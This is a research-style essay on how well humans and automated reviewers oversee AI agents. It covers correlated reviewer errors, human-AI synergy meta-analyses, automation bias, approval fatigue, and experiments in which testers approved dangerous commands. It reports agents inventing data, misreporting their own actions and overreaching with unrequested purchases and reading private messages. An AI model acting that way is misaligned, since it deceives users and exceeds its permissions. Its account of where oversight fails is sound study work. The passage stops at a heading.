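An average error rate doesn't show how errors are spread across jobs. Suppose half of an agent's jobs never go wrong, while the other half fail at a rate of 2% per step. The average starts at 1%, but 62% of 69-step jobs succeed, compared with 50% if every job had the same 1% rate. After 69 steps, four in five of the surviving jobs are the kind that never go wrong, so the failure rate appears to have dropped to 0.4% per step, although each job's own rate is unchanged.

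This problem has complicated attempts to describe agents with a single number. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute a person would need for the task. In 2026, he concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual success curves can't establish such a decline, because a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates can produce the same curve.

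Data from METR, which measures how long a task agents can complete, suggest that tasks differ greatly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed half the time. If all tasks shared the same constant failure rate, it would be only about three times shorter.

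Repeated runs of the same task give more direct evidence. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of METR's sets of repeated runs. In 83% of the sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Zhao's own analysis of the METR data doesn't settle whether failure becomes more likely over the course of a task, because the answer depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

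In the refund shop, the spread of errors determines which refunds are worth reviewing. If the clerk's rates are the same for every refund, the average p still gives the correct total for E, but relying on it can lead the shop to review the wrong cases. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 refunds are routine and the agent gets 4 of them wrong, while the other 200 involve split parcels and it gets 46 wrong. The average error rate is 5%, as in the table's first row, where reviewing everything left about 33 wrong refunds. Reviewing only the split parcels takes a fifth of the work and leaves about 27, because the clerk no longer spoils routine refunds.

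This works only when the agent's failures are limited to recognisable cases. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. With such an agent, the clerk can't safely skip any group of refunds.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Princeton's results page *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829. If the model had a 79.5% chance of success on every task, five runs of each would give a consistency of about 0.48, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. The model behaves less predictably on open-ended work. Princeton's *Agent* page uses a broader consistency score that also covers the actions taken and resources used, and lists 0.84 for the airline tasks and 0.61 for the team's general-assistant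 benchmark.

Wan and colleagues also found that models with similar best attempts differed in consistency. Across all tasks, the share a model solved at least once in five runs ranged from 85% to 92%, while the share it solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. The best-of-five figure matters little to a shop whose agent pays refunds directly, since it can't pay five times and keep the best result. It would be more relevant if the agent drafted several refunds and the clerk could reliably pick the correct one.

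A shop should therefore estimate p separately for each kind of case and run the same cases several times. It should do the same for d, because the cases that confuse the agent may confuse the clerk too.

### Shared blind spots

Adding a second check seems an obvious way to catch what the first one misses. If two checks each miss 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. But checks often fail on the same cases. If their miss rates are m₁ and m₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the probability that both miss an error is

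m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two checks each miss 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of errors. The second check catches 80% of all errors, but only 40% of those the first missed.

*Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a formal model of organisations that combine people and agents, includes two mechanisms that could produce such a correlation. In one, agents working on the same task sometimes share a source of error. In the other, a reviewer sometimes copies an earlier decision instead of making her own. If either mechanism occurred half the time, the error rate would rise from 4% to 12%.

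The remedies differ, though. If the clerk decides what the refund should be before she sees the agent's answer, she can't copy it. This won't help if the order database is wrong, because she and the agent will rely on the same bad record.

A reviewer who relies on the agent's summary has both problems, since she sees only the agent's version of the facts and already knows its answer. An ambiguous refund policy can also mislead her and the agent in the same way. *Recursive Organization Improvement* assumes that people's private errors are independent of the agents'. That is a reasonable starting point for blind review, but too optimistic for a reviewer working from the agent's summary.

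The evidence for correlated errors is strongest among AI reviewers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula for the effective number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten judges with that correlation, it gives about 3.5, so the shop could pay for ten automated opinions and get roughly the information of three or four independent ones.

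Using a different model as the reviewer may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, but also between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different type of AI judge and found that both tended to be wrong in the same places. The researchers could not tell whether shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters was responsible.

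A weaker reviewer can be the better addition if its misses overlap less with those of the existing check. Suppose an automated check misses 20% of errors. Adding a second automated check with the same miss rate leaves 12% of errors undetected if the correlation between the two checks' misses is 0.5. Adding a clerk who misses 40% of errors, but whose misses are independent of the software's, leaves only 8%. If the two checks look for different faults, such as wrong amounts and wrong customers, the correlation can even be negative, and together they will miss fewer errors than if their misses were independent.

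### When extra reviewers make things worse

Adding a reviewer increases false alarms, even when the reviewers are independent. Suppose the shop adds a second clerk with the same 60% detection rate, and either clerk can object to a refund. Together they notice 84% of errors, but they also question almost 10% of correct refunds. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, the second clerk lowers the final error rate only from 3.25% to 3.1%, while doubling the reviewing time.

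Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that extra protection can also change how people behave. He was writing about proposals to add security forces at US nuclear facilities after the September 11 attacks, and gave three reasons why more guards might reduce security: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

In a common-mode error, a single fault defeats several safeguards, as when two clerks trust the same misleading summary. Social shirking is when each person does less because others are there. Two independent clerks who each catch 60% of errors would together miss 16%. If each relies on the other and catches only 35%, they would miss 42%, more than the 40% that one attentive clerk would miss alone.

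Overcompensation means taking greater risks because the system seems well protected. The shop might give the agent harder complaints because a clerk now checks its work. With the values in the table's first row, the reviewed workflow produces as many wrong refunds as the agent alone did on the easier cases once the agent's error rate rises from 5% to about 9%.

The argument shows that these effects are possible, but not how large they are. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a generic security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that the mechanisms are coherent, but its results depend on assumptions about how the guards behave.

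Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, a response to Sagan, adds that when there are more guards, each may feel less like a valued member of a team. He cites interviews suggesting that similar effects occurred at some US plants after security requirements increased. He concludes that the number of guards needs careful thought, but that having more could still bring a substantial benefit.

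For the refund shop, two independent clerks will miss fewer errors than one clerk alone as long as each still catches more than about 37% of them when paired. The shop can test this by placing known errors in the refunds they review and comparing each clerk's detection rate with and without a colleague.

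## Do people and AI together do better than either alone?

The claim that a person with an AI system does better than the same person alone is easy to confuse with the claim that the pair does better than either alone. Suppose the refund clerk decides 90% of cases correctly by herself, the agent decides 96% correctly by itself, and the two together decide 94% correctly. Then only the first claim is true, and the shop would make the fewest mistakes by letting the agent work alone.

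Researchers call the first kind of gain human augmentation and the second human–AI synergy:

augmentation = pair − human

synergy = pair − max(human, AI)

In the example, augmentation is +4 points and synergy is −2 points. Augmentation is the more useful measure for a hospital that must keep a doctor in charge however capable the software is. The refund shop could let its agent pay refunds without human review, so it also needs to know the synergy.

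### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest early body of evidence. This meta-analysis pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers. It includes only experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how the person alone, the AI alone and the pair performed.

The experiments scored different things, such as accuracy, error and quality. To put them on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly

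g = (pair's mean score − baseline's mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

with a small correction for small samples. Their statistical model let the true effect differ between experiments and allowed for the fact that comparisons from the same experiment aren't independent.

People working with AI did much better than people working alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people without it. But the pair did slightly worse than the better partner, whether person or AI, did alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

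Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as showing that human-AI teams perform worse on average "than either alone", but the average team in it did better than the person alone.

### Which partner was stronger

The averages combine cases with very different results. The pair did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

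One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows how this can happen. It used the same interface and participant pool for several tasks, and in two of them the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people working with the AI 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people working with the AI 90%.

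The residual-error model from the previous section describes the contrast well. The AI's error rate, p, was 27% in both tasks. With the hotel reviews, people changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, so the error rate rose to 31%. With the birds, it fell to 10%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis is plausible because a clerk who can't tell a valid refund from an invalid one has no basis for overruling the agent.

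An approval step that reduces errors may start adding them when a team switches to a better agent, as the residual-error model also predicts. However, the meta-analysis compares different experiments and doesn't follow any one team as its AI improves.

### Decisions and creations

The difference between kinds of task was also statistically significant. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but better in creation tasks, such as writing text or making images (g = 0.19). The gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be zero.

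Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks split naturally between a person and an AI; for example, the person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine detail to the AI. But in most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the answers. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned different subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments the confidence interval is wide (−0.42 to 0.87).

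Approving a refund is a decision task. A clerk who approves or rejects a payment the agent has already worked out is making the same decision a second time, an arrangement that did badly in the experiments. Preparing a reply to an angry customer is closer to a creation task, and the clerk may add more there.

The evidence is a limited guide to agents. In more than 95% of the experiments, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so nothing happened until the person acted. Most of the AI systems were also older than today's language models. Results varied so widely between experiments that the average is of little use for predicting how a particular workflow will perform.

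### Does the result hold for generative AI?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they built AI agents that search for new studies, extract the numbers and update the results. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, almost none of them from the earlier set.

People with generative AI again did better than people without it (g = 0.53), and human-AI pairs again did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

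Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons (about 9%) included the AI working alone. The rest can show whether people do better with AI, but not whether the AI would have done just as well without them.

Dividing the task between the person and the AI was the only feature associated with better results on both measures. The researchers treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, since the studies that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

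AI agents ran the review, which adds some uncertainty. An agent from a different model family rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% on full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers, whose own checks were equally small, note that models from different families may make similar errors.

### Could people learn to do better?

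Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They reviewed all 74 papers and found that the typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten studies had a condition that showed people the correct answer after each case.

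When people got this feedback, the pair did slightly better than the better partner alone (g = 0.12), and when they didn't, slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain when people got feedback (g = 0.30) and a clear loss when they didn't (g = −0.31). This would make sense if explanations persuade people whether or not the AI is right, and feedback teaches them which explanations to believe.

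The gain with both is based on 24 comparisons, and none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the link may have another cause. It still suggests a practical problem with approval gates, which is that reviewers seldom learn how their decisions turned out. If a clerk approves a refund to a fraudster, the loss may appear in the accounts three months later under someone else's name. To help her improve, the shop would have to trace the outcomes of her decisions and show them to her while she still remembers the cases.

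### Studies of agents that act

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis mostly tested advice. Four more recent projects tested agents that carry out multi-step work and measured what happens when a person helps. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI, the browsing and coding agent described earlier. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) is a browser extension in which an agent proposes each step and a person can take over. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), people and agents worked on shared documents at the same time. For *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), who work at the freelance marketplace Upwork, gave agents real jobs from the site and had freelancers correct the results.

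| Study | Tasks | Who played the human | Agent alone | Human alone | Together | Human effort counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues | 162 research questions | A language model | 30.3% correct | 92% (published figure) | 42.6% or 51.9% | Requests for help, not time |
| Ou and colleagues | 27 web tasks | Three of the researchers | 48% | 89% | 95% | Steps, not time |
| Shao and colleagues | Travel plans, literature reviews, data analysis | 99 people in 150 sessions | Used as the baseline | Not compared | Preferred to the agent's work in 66% to 86% of cases | Actions, not time saved |
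| Yi and colleagues | 322 simple freelance jobs | Expert freelancers | 20% to 40% of jobs completed | Not compared | 32% to 51% | Duration and cost |

In all four, the pair did better than the agent alone. Only the first two include a result for the human alone, and of those, only CowPilot's pair also did better than the human.

#### Magentic-UI: a simulated helper

Mozannar and colleagues replaced the user with a language model. A model stronger than the agent's own raised the success rate from 30.3% to 42.6%. The same model as the agent's, given notes that included a human-written plan for solving the task, raised it to 51.9%.

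The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks with the first helper and 4.3% with the second, which suggests that a few well-placed questions can help a lot. But the helper also gave the final answer whenever the agent failed to produce one, which happened in 18% of tasks with the knowledgeable helper. In some tasks, the helper also accidentally revealed the answer.

In the same work, Magentic-UI running on the stronger model with no helper got 42.5% of questions right, close to the 42.6% for the weak agent advised by a strong model. The two results come from different sets of questions in the same benchmark, so the match may be partly luck. But it suggests that the advised agent did about as well as the strong model would have done alone, which is augmentation without synergy.

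Real users can also let errors through. In the Magentic-UI sessions described earlier, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that 16 of the 31 completed attempts gave a wrong result.

#### CowPilot: the pair beats both partners

CowPilot shows the user each proposed step for up to five seconds and then carries it out unless the user objects. With GPT-4o as the agent, people took an average of 1.1 steps per task themselves, compared with 9.9 when they worked alone. They usually stepped in when the agent was repeating a failed action or had clicked something obviously wrong.

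The advantage over people working alone is small. If each of the three researchers did all 27 tasks, the gap between 89% and 95% is about five attempts out of 81. The participants had also built the system, so they knew better than most users where it tends to fail. The step count also leaves out the effort of watching the agent, since a person who took one step still had to judge the six that the agent took.

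The team also tried a much weaker model, which completed 4% of the tasks alone. With a person's help it completed 81%, less than the 89% that people completed without it, and people had to take about four steps per task.

#### Collaborative Gym: better work, less often finished

In the Collaborative Gym study with real participants, people compared what they had produced with an agent to what an agent had produced alone from the same request. They preferred the joint work in 86% of cases for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for literature reviews. The judges were the intended users, which makes sense for a travel plan because it has to suit the traveller. Their preference is a weaker test of a data analysis, because a user may prefer the version she helped to make even if it contains an error.

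A simulated version, with a language model as the user and a limit of 30 steps, shows a drawback that the preferences don't reflect: some teams didn't finish, though joint work was often better when they did. For travel plans with GPT-4o, joint work raised the average quality of completed plans from 0.591 to 0.667 on a scale of 0 to 1, but lowered the share of plans completed from 87% to 74%. If an unfinished plan counts as zero, the average falls from 0.52 to 0.49. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same calculation gives a gain, from 0.57 to 0.64.

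Real participants always finished, because they kept going until they had a result. But Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the sessions with real participants, such as an agent that didn't report its progress or summarised its own actions wrongly. In 40%, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by ignoring what the user had already told it.

#### UpBench: one round of expert feedback

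UpBench is the closest of the four to reviewing finished work. An expert freelancer marked each result against a checklist of 5 to 20 requirements and wrote comments, and the agent then retried jobs it had failed. The share of jobs completed rose from 39.8% to 51.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 19.9% to 32.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 19.6% to 33.5% for GPT-5. The agents passed between 18% and 23% of the jobs they retried.

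The gains may overstate how much feedback helps. The study compares a first attempt with a second one made after comments, but agents' results vary from run to run, so some second attempts would succeed without any comments. The expert also based the comments on the same checklist used to decide whether the job passed, so the agent learned exactly which criteria it had failed. A client reviewing work without such a list would give vaguer advice. Upwork also has a commercial interest in the result because it earns its money from freelancers' work.

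The results also show the limits of review. When agents retried failed jobs after an expert had explained what was wrong, at least three quarters of those jobs still failed. In the residual-error model, this means the repair rate r was low.

#### A favourable test

Where these studies report how people did alone, people did far better than the agent. The 2024 meta-analysis found that human-AI pairs tend to do well when the person is the stronger partner. But the studies used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and other models of that period, and current agents do much better on many tasks. The gains may not carry over to tasks where the agent is now stronger.

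### What the human's time is worth

Pairing a person with an AI can improve accuracy and still not be worth the extra effort. Wang, Shao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford compared people and agents on 16 work tasks, from analysing attendance data to designing a logo, in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025). They hired 48 professionals, three for each task, and ran four agent set-ups on the same tasks.

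The agents finished at least 88% faster than the people and cost 90% to 96% less, but their work was worse. Some agents invented data to produce a plausible result. Others couldn't read the file they were given and looked for a different one. In both cases, a reviewer may receive a finished document that looks fine.

The professionals could use any software they liked, including AI. Those who used AI to help with parts of their usual workflow became 24.3% faster. Those who handed work over to AI became 17.7% slower, mainly because they had to check and debug what it produced. Because the professionals chose their own tools, the gap may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each approach. Still, the results show that delegating work to an AI can take a person more time than it saves.

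Yi and colleagues give a simple rule for when a more expensive arrangement pays. If s is the chance of success, V the value of a successful job and c the cost, the expected value is sV − c. Adding a reviewer is worthwhile when

V > (c₂ − c₁) / (s₂ − s₁)

where 1 is the agent alone and 2 is the agent with a reviewer. Suppose reviewing adds $10 to the average cost of a job. With the gain of 11.5 percentage points measured for Claude Sonnet 4, the job must be worth more than $87. The cost has to include the jobs that were fine already, because someone must check those to find out.

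Under this rule, a failure is worth nothing, but a bad result can also do damage. If each failure also costs L, V + L replaces V in the rule. With L = $50, review is worth paying for on any job worth more than $37.

### Medicine as a test

Most of the studies so far used benchmark questions or short tasks. Medical trials are larger, and researchers can check later whether the decision was right.

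#### Mammography: MASAI

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to one of two ways of reading their X-rays. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each examination. In the other, an AI system first scored the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the lower-risk examinations and two read the highest-risk ones. These radiologists could see the AI's score and marks.

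In the trial's 2025 results, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. False alarms affected 1.5% of women with AI and 1.4% without it, and radiologists made 44% fewer readings when they used AI.

Finding more cancers at screening could just mean finding more harmless ones, so the trial also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Its final report, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, gave rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's criterion that AI-supported reading not be appreciably worse. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of all the cancers diagnosed, compared with 73.8% for standard reading.

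This is strong evidence that people working with AI can match or beat people working without it, on a real outcome and with less work. It doesn't show that people and AI together do better than AI alone, because no group of women had their X-rays read only by the AI.

Two features of the trial carry over to agents. The AI decided how much human attention each case received. A shop that uses an agent for refunds could likewise have AI send doubtful payments to two clerks and ordinary ones to one. The researchers also measured errors independently of the reviewers, using the cancers that appeared later. The shop could do the same by following up a sample of refunds after a few months.

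Other features of the radiology setting don't apply to overseeing agents. The radiologist can judge the same X-ray the AI sees, while a person reviewing an agent often sees only its summary. The radiology AI only gives a score, so it can't harm anyone before the radiologist reads it. For each examination, a trained radiologist makes one decision of a familiar kind, but an agent may make dozens of different decisions in a job its reviewer has never done.

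#### Physicians overseeing AMIE

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a setup closer to an approval gate. A version of AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, interviewed patients by text but was not allowed to give individual medical advice. It wrote a case summary with a proposed diagnosis and plan, which a physician reviewed and edited before any of it went to the patient.

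The researchers compared this with two groups, one of physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both groups did the interviews under the same restriction and also sent their drafts to an overseeing physician. Across 60 scenarios, evaluators rated AMIE's interviews and drafts higher than those of either group, and the final decisions were better too. Overseeing AMIE took physicians less time than full consultations had taken in earlier work.

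The patients were actors, so the study measured expert ratings rather than health outcomes. Clinicians normally discuss a diagnosis with the patient as they go, so the restriction was unusual for them and may have put them at a disadvantage. Physicians reviewed the drafts in every group, so the main comparison is between two ways of preparing a case for review and doesn't measure how much the review itself added.

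For agents, the useful part is AMIE's design, in which the system gathers information freely but can't take the step that affects the patient, and the physician can edit its draft instead of only accepting or refusing it. The refund agent could work the same way, free to read orders and ask customers questions but without permission to issue refunds. The comparison no longer holds when an agent's intermediate steps have effects of their own, because no single draft then contains everything a reviewer needs to approve.

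### Routine performance and failure

These results all average over cases where the AI worked well and cases where it failed. Research on older automation, such as autopilots and control-room systems, has often measured the two separately.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. The stages are gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at any stage or takes on later stages.

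As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and people's workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people performed worse and knew less about what was happening. These problems were most likely when automation went from interpreting information to choosing the action.

A language-model agent is past that line, since it both chooses actions and carries them out. The experiments predate such agents, so we can't use them to estimate how large the effect would be for a refund clerk, but the mechanism seems likely to apply. A clerk who works out each refund herself knows which orders came in two parcels. If she only approves the agent's payments, she may not notice when it starts to mix those orders up.

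A small calculation shows how an average can hide the problem. If the automation fails in a share q of cases, average performance is

(1 − q) × routine performance + q × performance under failure

Suppose, for illustration, that people with light automation get 95% of routine cases right and 80% of the cases where the automation fails, while people with heavy automation get 98% and 50% right. If the automation fails in 1% of cases, heavy automation has the better average, 97.5% against 94.9%, and it stays ahead until the failure rate exceeds about 9%. A manager who looks only at the average would choose heavy automation, even though people would then get half of the failure cases wrong instead of a fifth.

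### Rare and severe errors

Vaccaro and colleagues raise a related objection to their own measure. In fields such as radiology and bail decisions, a few rare errors can do far more harm than all the common ones. Even if an AI alone is more accurate on average than a person and the AI together, it may be worth keeping a person who prevents some of those rare errors. They recommend measures that weight errors by the harm they do.

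Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refunds and makes 200 mistakes of $20 and one of $20,000, for a total loss of $24,000. A clerk who reviews the refunds misjudges some small ones, which raises the number of $20 mistakes to 300, but she has a 50% chance of stopping the large one. The expected loss is then $6,000 + $10,000 = $16,000. Together they make about 50% more mistakes than the agent alone but lose a third less money, so a study that measured only accuracy would find that adding the clerk made the results worse.

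A person and an AI together can also be more accurate without being better protected against serious mistakes. For example, a clerk may catch many small mistakes but miss the one that matters because it looks like an ordinary request and arrives on a busy afternoon.

The studies of agents are too small to show which is more common. If no severe error occurs in n independent tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For UpBench's 322 jobs, that limit is almost 1 in 100. For CowPilot's 81 attempts, it is about 1 in 27, and higher if attempts at the same task tend to fail together. A shop that pays 1,000 refunds a day couldn't accept $20,000 mistakes at either rate.

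Comparing two arrangements takes far more data. An experiment would need about 47,000 tasks with review and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting that review halves a severe error rate of 1 in 1,000. MASAI, with more than 100,000 women, is about that size. Its two arms had 82 and 93 interval cancers, and the trial couldn't establish whether the AI had reduced their number.

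## Do people stop harmful actions when asked to approve them?

An approval gate prevents harm only if the reviewer refuses harmful requests. People refused about 14% of dangerous commands in one August 2026 experiment and about 60% of unrequested actions in another from the same month. Older research on automation bias, approval fatigue and the low-prevalence effect helps explain why people approve actions they should refuse, and why the two figures differ so much.

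### Automation bias

Automation bias, or relying too much on an automated system, can persist even when people know the system makes mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft on a computer. They followed a target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

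The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. In six of them, it gave no alert. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, while students without it missed 0.18. In the other six, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed this wrong advice an average of 3.92 times, and 23% followed it every time.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. They also knew that it could be wrong and that the instruments couldn't, but this didn't lead them to check. Even so, they gave more correct responses overall than the students without an aid (about 89 out of 100, compared with 84), because the aid was usually right.

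A clerk who is asked to approve an agent's refunds is in a similar position. The agent has already chosen a payment, so she needs a reason to disagree, and she has to open the order to find one.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many similar prompts. Research on it predates AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell as evidence that people accept consent dialogs with little thought when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 brain-imaging study as evidence that people pay less attention to warnings as they see them repeatedly.

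It is hard to tell fatigue from justified trust, since a person who has seen an agent do well has good reason to approve more. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people reviewing code written by agents came to approve more of it and wrote 28% fewer comments. The paper favours habituation as the explanation, arguing that a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. It can't rule out trust, though, and better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. Separating habituation from trust requires cases in which the researchers already know whether the reviewer should approve.

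### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

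People may miss rare targets because they stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything, or because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards improved detection of rare targets, but that rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

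In the residual-error model, the clerk's detection rate was fixed, but the low-prevalence effect suggests that this rate falls as the agent improves. That fits Passi and Singh's claim that reliable agents can be harder to oversee. But people in the experiments mostly searched for a shape or object in an image, so the exact rates measured there don't carry over to reading approval requests.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

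Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared people with an automated reviewer, a classifier that allows or blocks each action a coding agent attempts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's requests. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what.

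Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how the decisions overlapped, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

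| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 harmful commands that the software allowed, or about 5%. If the testers and the software had both checked every command, with either able to block it, together they would have stopped 89.6% of the harmful ones, barely more than the software alone.

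Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed about the same.

The fall is weaker evidence of approval fatigue than it seems, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who saw it after 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Choosing the command's position at random would remove much of this concern, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

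### How far to trust the 13.6%

The sample is large enough to place the average between roughly 12% and 16%. The main doubt is whether this average applies to ordinary work.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose. A developer who could lose her own database might read more carefully, and research on pilots partly supports this. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to create this accountability experimentally, performance didn't change significantly. Giving someone responsibility for an agent may therefore not be enough to make her check it. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

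Because each person saw only one dangerous command, the results can't show how much reviewers differ. The average catch rate of 13.6% could mean that everyone catches about one in seven dangerous commands, or that a few people catch nearly all of them and the rest almost none. In the second case, a company could catch many more by choosing its reviewers well.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so the experiment provides a detection rate for the residual-error model but not a false-alarm rate.

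Anthropic also sells the product it tested, and it published the result in the announcement that made the automated reviewer the default. The automated reviewer targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so the test favoured it if the planted commands came mostly from those categories. That would affect the comparison between people and the automated reviewer more than the result for people alone, since 910 people still approved a command that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous.

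Anthropic's usage data are less informative about whether users catch harmful actions, because most permission prompts are for safe ones. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many approve by reflex. But if one prompt in 1,000 is for a harmful action, a user who rejects every harmful action and one who rejects none could both approve 97% of prompts.

### Yan's simulated day

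Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and personal finance. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other 7, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the person had asked for.

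One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model allowed 8 of the actions and asked the participants about the other 10, which included all 7 cases of overreach. The third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Arrangement | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
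|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model filters actions first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Self-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. Their false-alarm rate was therefore about 6%, and both rates were very close to those of the clerk in the residual-error example, who had a 60% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. Filtering out safe actions reduced the number of prompts, but people didn't block more overreach.

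#### Why self-written rules blocked less

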